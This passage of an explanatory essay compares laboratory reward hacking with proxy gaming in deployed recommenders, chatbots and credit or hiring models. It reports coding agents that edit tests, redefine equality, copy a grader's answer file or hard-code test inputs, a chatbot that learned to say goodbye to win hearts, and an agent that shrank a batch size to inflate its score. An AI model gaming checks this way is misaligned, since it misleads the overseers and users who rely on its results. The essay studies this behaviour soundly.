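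Even full compliance would leave most of the four tests unmet, because an audit of selection rates doesn't measure whether the people selected can do the job. An audit can also miss disparities, because the law allows it to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling hid the adverse impact in pymetrics's results.

### The record that would make a convincing case

An investigator would first need the objective as the company wrote it. This means dated copies of the ranking formula or training reward, the metric that decided which versions to launch, and documents from the time explaining what it was for. X's published weights supply part of this, but they don't show which results persuaded staff to keep them. A company's statements after a scandal are much weaker evidence of its original goal.

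The proxy's history matters as much as its latest value. Suppose a feed's comment rate rose by 5 per cent in one year and 15 per cent over two. Records of the versions tried during that time, including the rejected ones, could show whether the system kept finding more posts of a particular kind and when staff first learned of a problem.

The goal has to be measured in a way that nobody used to train the model or choose between versions. For a feed, the measure could be a survey of a fresh random sample of users, with the questions fixed in advance. For a hiring screen, it could be managers' assessments of employees' work, made without seeing the screen's scores. A lender that wants long-run profit would need the full history of each loan, including losses that appear after its model's prediction period ends.

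Finally, some users, applicants or borrowers would have to stay on the old system long enough to show the difference. Facebook did this for two years with its penalties for low-quality posts. Because creators' responses to a new ranking also reach people on the old one, a platform might have to keep whole countries on the old ranking instead of individual users. For hiring and lending, the comparison would also have to include some people the model would have rejected.

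With these records, an investigator could check whether the shortfall grew with optimisation and shrank when engineers closed the loophole.

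## How do these cases differ from laboratory reward hacking?

Laboratory researchers can write the true goal down as a number, so they can directly measure how well a system achieves it, while investigators of a deployed system have to infer this. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* describes a very simple case. A simulated robot on a five-by-five grid can deal with each of four pieces of dirt by carrying it to a bin or covering it with a rug. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of squares that don't look dirty, which can reach 24. The true reward is the number of pieces that end up in the bin. A robot trained on the sensor's count reached 23 but put no dirt in the bin.

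A second robot was trained with a penalty for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it, along with some examples of proper cleaning. Its sensor count also reached 23, but it put two pieces of dirt in the bin. Anyone who saw only the sensor counts would have thought the two robots equally good. Outsiders who see only a company's engagement figures are in much the same position.

### Where true reward turns down

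Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well the true goal is met as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

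The experiments optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is trained to raise its proxy score. With both methods, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which expresses how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they started. If d is the square root of K, the true reward under best-of-n sampling followed

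R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast the reward climbs at first and β how soon over-optimisation overtakes the gains. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the true reward is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and is back to zero at d = 4. Under reinforcement learning, a similar formula with log d in place of the second d fitted better. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula after trying up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

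The downturn in the true reward matters because ordinary error can't easily produce it. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, with both normally distributed. Picking higher proxy scores then always raises the expected true reward, though by less than the scores suggest. Half of the apparent gain is real if the noise varies as much as the true reward does, but the true reward barely moves if the noise varies far more. A noisy reward model could therefore be enough to explain a case like Kuaishou's OneRec, where the proxy rose while the goal barely changed.

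The "true" reward in this experiment was also a model's output, so the curve shows a growing gap between two models, not between a model and people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the experiment as the closest forerunner of its own work, and notes that other researchers later found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A company could trace such a curve only by giving groups of users versions of its system optimised to different degrees and comparing the results on a better measure than the proxy.

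### Language models that exploit tests

Much of the recent laboratory work concerns coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs. Developers often judge an agent's code by whether it passes automated tests, so the tests are a proxy for working software.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or by redefining equality so that every comparison returned true. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of one set of tasks from large software projects, but on only 2.9 per cent of a set of short programming puzzles. On another version of the puzzles, telling GPT-5 to stop and report any flawed test cut its cheating from 92 per cent to 1 per cent.

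These rates describe what agents do when honest success is impossible. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, left an honest route open and found much lower rates, from 0 to 13.9 per cent across 13 models. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log file for certain records, but it found the grader's answer file and copied from it. Closing such loopholes reduced exploits by 88 per cent without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

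In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) put the shortcut in the data. In one task, the same sources, such as users or devices, appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a source's typical value instead of learning to predict it. This does not work on a hidden test with new sources, so the researchers can measure failure independently. Seven agents took shortcuts in 57 per cent of runs overall. The rate was 76 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 per cent for Kimi K2.5, although more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments.

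In half of the runs in that study, agents were told only to get the best public score, so an agent that used a lookup table was arguably following its instructions. In the other half, an explicit rule prohibited such shortcuts, but the rate of shortcuts fell only from 60 to 54 per cent. When they took a shortcut, six of the seven agents usually showed in writing that they had noticed it or doubted the method.

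*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests of single features and withheld tests that combined them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent can build each feature without gaming the tests and still fail to make the features work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that some of the gap came from lack of skill.

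Laboratory researchers can also compare related models before and after a particular kind of training. Thaman found an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but had heavy reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models and found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate by between 32 and 170 per cent. The models in some of these pairs also differ in other parts of their training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole increase.

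Some of their tests resemble office work. A customer service agent had to give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers checked whether it withheld the link more often from rude customers. A sales agent could reach its quota only by recording sales that didn't qualify. Reinforcement learning raised exploit rates by 43 per cent on average in non-coding settings, compared with 301 per cent in coding settings, possibly because so much of the training consisted of coding tasks.

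Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the results are better evidence of what encourages exploits than of how often today's agents use them.

### The two settings side by side

| | Laboratory | Deployed feed, hiring screen or lender |
|---|---|---|
| Is the true goal known? | Yes, or a hidden test defines it | The company states it loosely and may have several |
| Who is the optimiser? | One training run or one agent | A training algorithm, staff running experiments, or both |
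| How strongly does it search? | As strongly as the researchers choose | From hardly at all in hiring to intensively in some feeds |
| Can anyone repeat the run? | Yes, from the same starting point | Rarely, because users, content and the economy change |
| How sharp is the exploit? | Often a single trick that anyone can recognise | Usually a small shift across many decisions |
| How long does harm take to show? | Minutes to days | Weeks to years |
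| Do other people respond? | Seldom | Creators, applicants and borrowers adapt |
| Does the operator want it fixed? | Yes | Only if it hurts the operator, or the law requires it |

Reward hacking is harder to prove when the goal is vague, the run can't be repeated or the harm is slow, but none of these makes it less likely. Prasad and colleagues ran each combination of task, data size and instructions ten times, and saw the same agent take a shortcut on some attempts and ignore it on others. A company that trains one model and launches it sees only one attempt. If the model takes no shortcut on that attempt, the company learns little about what would happen on the next.

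The strength of the search affects how much reward hacking occurs. Fitting a hiring screen once to 50 employees leaves no opportunity to try a trick and repeat it, whereas Gao and colleagues used their proxy to choose among as many as 60,000 answers. More searching does not always increase reward hacking, though. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, extra rounds of coding widened the gap in some set-ups and left it fairly flat in others, but it never disappeared.

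Laboratory exploits look clear-cut partly because researchers design tasks that make exploits easy to recognise. Prasad and colleagues knew what the shortcuts were because they had planted them. A feed that makes each of a billion recommendations slightly more irritating could do far more harm than an agent that edits a test, but no single post would prove it. Clear-cut exploits also occur in production systems, as with OneRec's invalid codes, so the difference is one of degree.

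Deployed systems differ more deeply from laboratory ones in how other people respond and in what motivates the operator. When Thaman made the grader's files inaccessible to an agent, no creator or job applicant was looking for another way to exploit the system, and nobody lost revenue. When a platform closes a loophole, people may look for another, and the platform may lose revenue.

### Meta's chatbot and the heart reactions

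Meta's chatbot experiment combines features of both settings, since its training method came from laboratory work on language models and its results came from the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people using Meta AI can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The engineers chose hearts as a proxy for satisfaction partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

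A live A/B test then compared three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 throughout.

| | Hearts not rewarded | Weight of 0.1 on hearts | Weight of 0.3 on hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |

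The heavily weighted version began ending conversations unprompted, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot kept saying goodbye. It did this because people in the training data tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

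But the goodbyes explain very little of the 28 per cent increase. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. Even if the word doubled a reply's chance of a heart, that would add only about 2 per cent to the number of hearts. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. Users may have liked that tone and been no worse off for it, so it would be a mistake to call the whole increase reward hacking.

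Of the four tests, the case is strongest on cause. The goodbyes became more common as the weight on hearts increased, and the engineers could trace them to a pattern in the data. The engineers describe their goal as giving people "utility, delight, and trust", which is clearly distinct from hearts, and hearts did rise. The evidence of a shortfall is weaker. The fall in helpfulness was measured by a reward model used in the training, not by users, and some fall is expected when training gives more weight to another aim. The figures also don't reproduce Gao and colleagues' curve, because helpfulness fell at the first step instead of rising first.

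This exploit did reach the public, at least for the length of the test. The engineers judged the lightly weighted version a better balance, although a team that looked only at the reaction count would have picked the other one. They say the goodbyes limit how far they can optimise for hearts.

### Agents that tune recommenders

Several companies now use language-model agents to do the work of recommendation engineers. An agent proposes a change to the recommender, writes the code, trains the new version and keeps the change if it improves an offline score, which serves as the proxy. Staff run the same experimental cycle by hand, but much more slowly.

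Google's system is the clearest example of an agent finding an exploit. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a large production recommender. In an exploratory session, it cut the batch size, the number of examples the model handles at once, from about 8,000 to 1,000. The model has to pick out the item a user chose from the other items in the same batch, so a smaller batch makes the task easier. A random guess would be right about once in 1,000 tries instead of once in 8,000. The score went up although the recommender had not improved.

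Staff noticed and reversed the change, so this exploit never reached users. The same paper also reports a test on live traffic, but that test used a model from the main run, which raised Google's measure of user satisfaction by 3.77 per cent. The batch-size case fits the four tests fairly well, but the shortfall follows from how the score works and nobody measured it on users.

NetEase, a Chinese games company, has a similar system for the feeds in its gaming community app. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the risk that this system will accept changes that scored well only by luck. It can accept a change after a single offline run, and each accepted version becomes the standard for the next comparison. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, and five of them happen to beat the current standard by the required 0.001. The log will show five improvements totalling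 at least 0.005, but the recommender will be no better than when it started. Zhang and colleagues call this a "KEEP ratchet".

Zhang and colleagues had reason to worry, because a check that would have raised the threshold for promotion when scores were noisy was switched off during the period they audited. Across 1,586 experiments, the middle half of the measured changes spanned only 0.0012 to 0.0013, hardly more than the 0.001 threshold used in their analysis. This spread reflects both chance and real differences between changes, so it can't show how many promotions were mistaken, and they give no estimate.

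Accepting lucky results isn't quite reward hacking, because the agent hasn't found a behaviour that reliably earns a higher score. It would pass the first two tests and perhaps the third, but not the fourth. Lucky results could also reach the public only indirectly, because engineers choose which candidates go into a live test and a further review decides on a full launch. The system produced nine launches with gains in live tests. The records don't connect them to particular offline promotions, so some may have been built on a lucky baseline, but each also had to succeed with real users.

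At Pinterest, an agent edits a recommender's internal numbers directly. In *Weight Coding*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that a single measurement of these edits can be misleading. When they re-measured edits that had changed the main score by more than one percentage point on the first day's data, 23 per cent had the opposite effect on another day.

Pinterest's engineers also describe a loophole in the metric, which ranked the right item by counting how many others the model scored strictly higher. A diagnostic edit made the items' representations collapse together, so more of them tied, and the share of right items ranked in the top ten rose from 62.6 to 63.9 per cent. The engineers then counted ties against the model. Because the edit was a diagnostic, it shows that the loophole existed but not that the agent would have used it. The engineers also keep some days' data out of the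 agent's search and approve every live test. Edited versions that reached users increased saves from that source of recommendations by 8.4 to 10.7 per cent.

### What each inference has to assume

Some people say the field cases prove that reward hacking is already widespread. For that to be true, the cited cases must actually be reward hacking, and many of the best known, including the health-care algorithm and Amazon's CV tool, are not, because their failures had other causes. The remaining cases must also represent many others that nobody has reported.

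Reward hacking is plausibly common when engineers optimise hard against a predicted or offline score. Engineers at Meta, Google, Kuaishou and JD.com all describe something like it, and unsolved cases probably go unpublished. But nobody has counted the projects in which nothing went wrong, such as a Pinterest video recommender that was trained against simulated users and whose gains carried over to real ones. Laboratory rates can't show how common reward hacking is in deployed systems, because a 57 per cent rate on tasks with planted shortcuts is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary work.

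"Widespread" can also mean that the harm is widespread, which additionally requires exploits to last long enough to affect many people. The batch-size trick stayed in Google's offline tests, and "bye" appeared in fewer than 3% of the chatbot's replies even in the worst version.

Most deployed systems lack some abilities that advanced AI agents have. Prasad and colleagues' agents often described a shortcut in words before using it, but a credit model can't do that or rewrite its own tests. Evidence from lending therefore has little bearing on whether a capable agent will deliberately get round its overseers. The broader conclusion, that feeds and credit models can't tell us anything about advanced AI, holds only if they lack whatever drives reward hacking in advanced systems.

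The supposed divide between these systems and language models does not hold for Meta's chatbot or for the agents at Google, NetEase and Pinterest. Meta's chatbot is a language model. Meta trained it against a learned reward, using methods close to those that developers use elsewhere, and it picked up a habit because the reward model scored that habit too highly. The agents at the other three companies are language models that work on recommenders.

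Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that reward hacking will get worse as AI improves, and that the field cases are an early sign. They argue that any score compresses a complicated goal, so very different behaviours can earn the same score, and a stronger optimiser is better at finding the easiest of them. Their argument assumes that greater ability helps a system find shortcuts more than it helps the system do the job properly.

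Experiments have produced mixed results on whether more capable models hack rewards more. Gao and colleagues compared language models of two sizes and found that the larger one over-optimised no more than the smaller. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models. Zhong and colleagues generally saw more cheating from more capable models, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In Thaman's tests, models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

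These findings may be consistent if the choice depends on how hard the intended solution is compared with the shortcut. Prasad and colleagues' results mostly fit this explanation. Agents took shortcuts in 71 per cent of runs with 100 rows of data and 48 per cent with 100,000, where the intended signal is easier to learn. The exception was the task with repeated sources, in which the rate didn't fall as the data grew, perhaps because looking up the answer remained the easiest way to score well. If so, the most worrying goals are those that stay hard to achieve while their proxies stay easy to raise. Users' long-term satisfaction with a feed is a reasonable example, with engagement as the proxy.

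The field cases are more informative than laboratory ones about whether organisations notice reward hacking. Google's staff could see a changed batch size in the code, and Meta's engineers found the goodbyes by reading replies, but Facebook's loss from relaxing its clickbait penalties took two years to appear.
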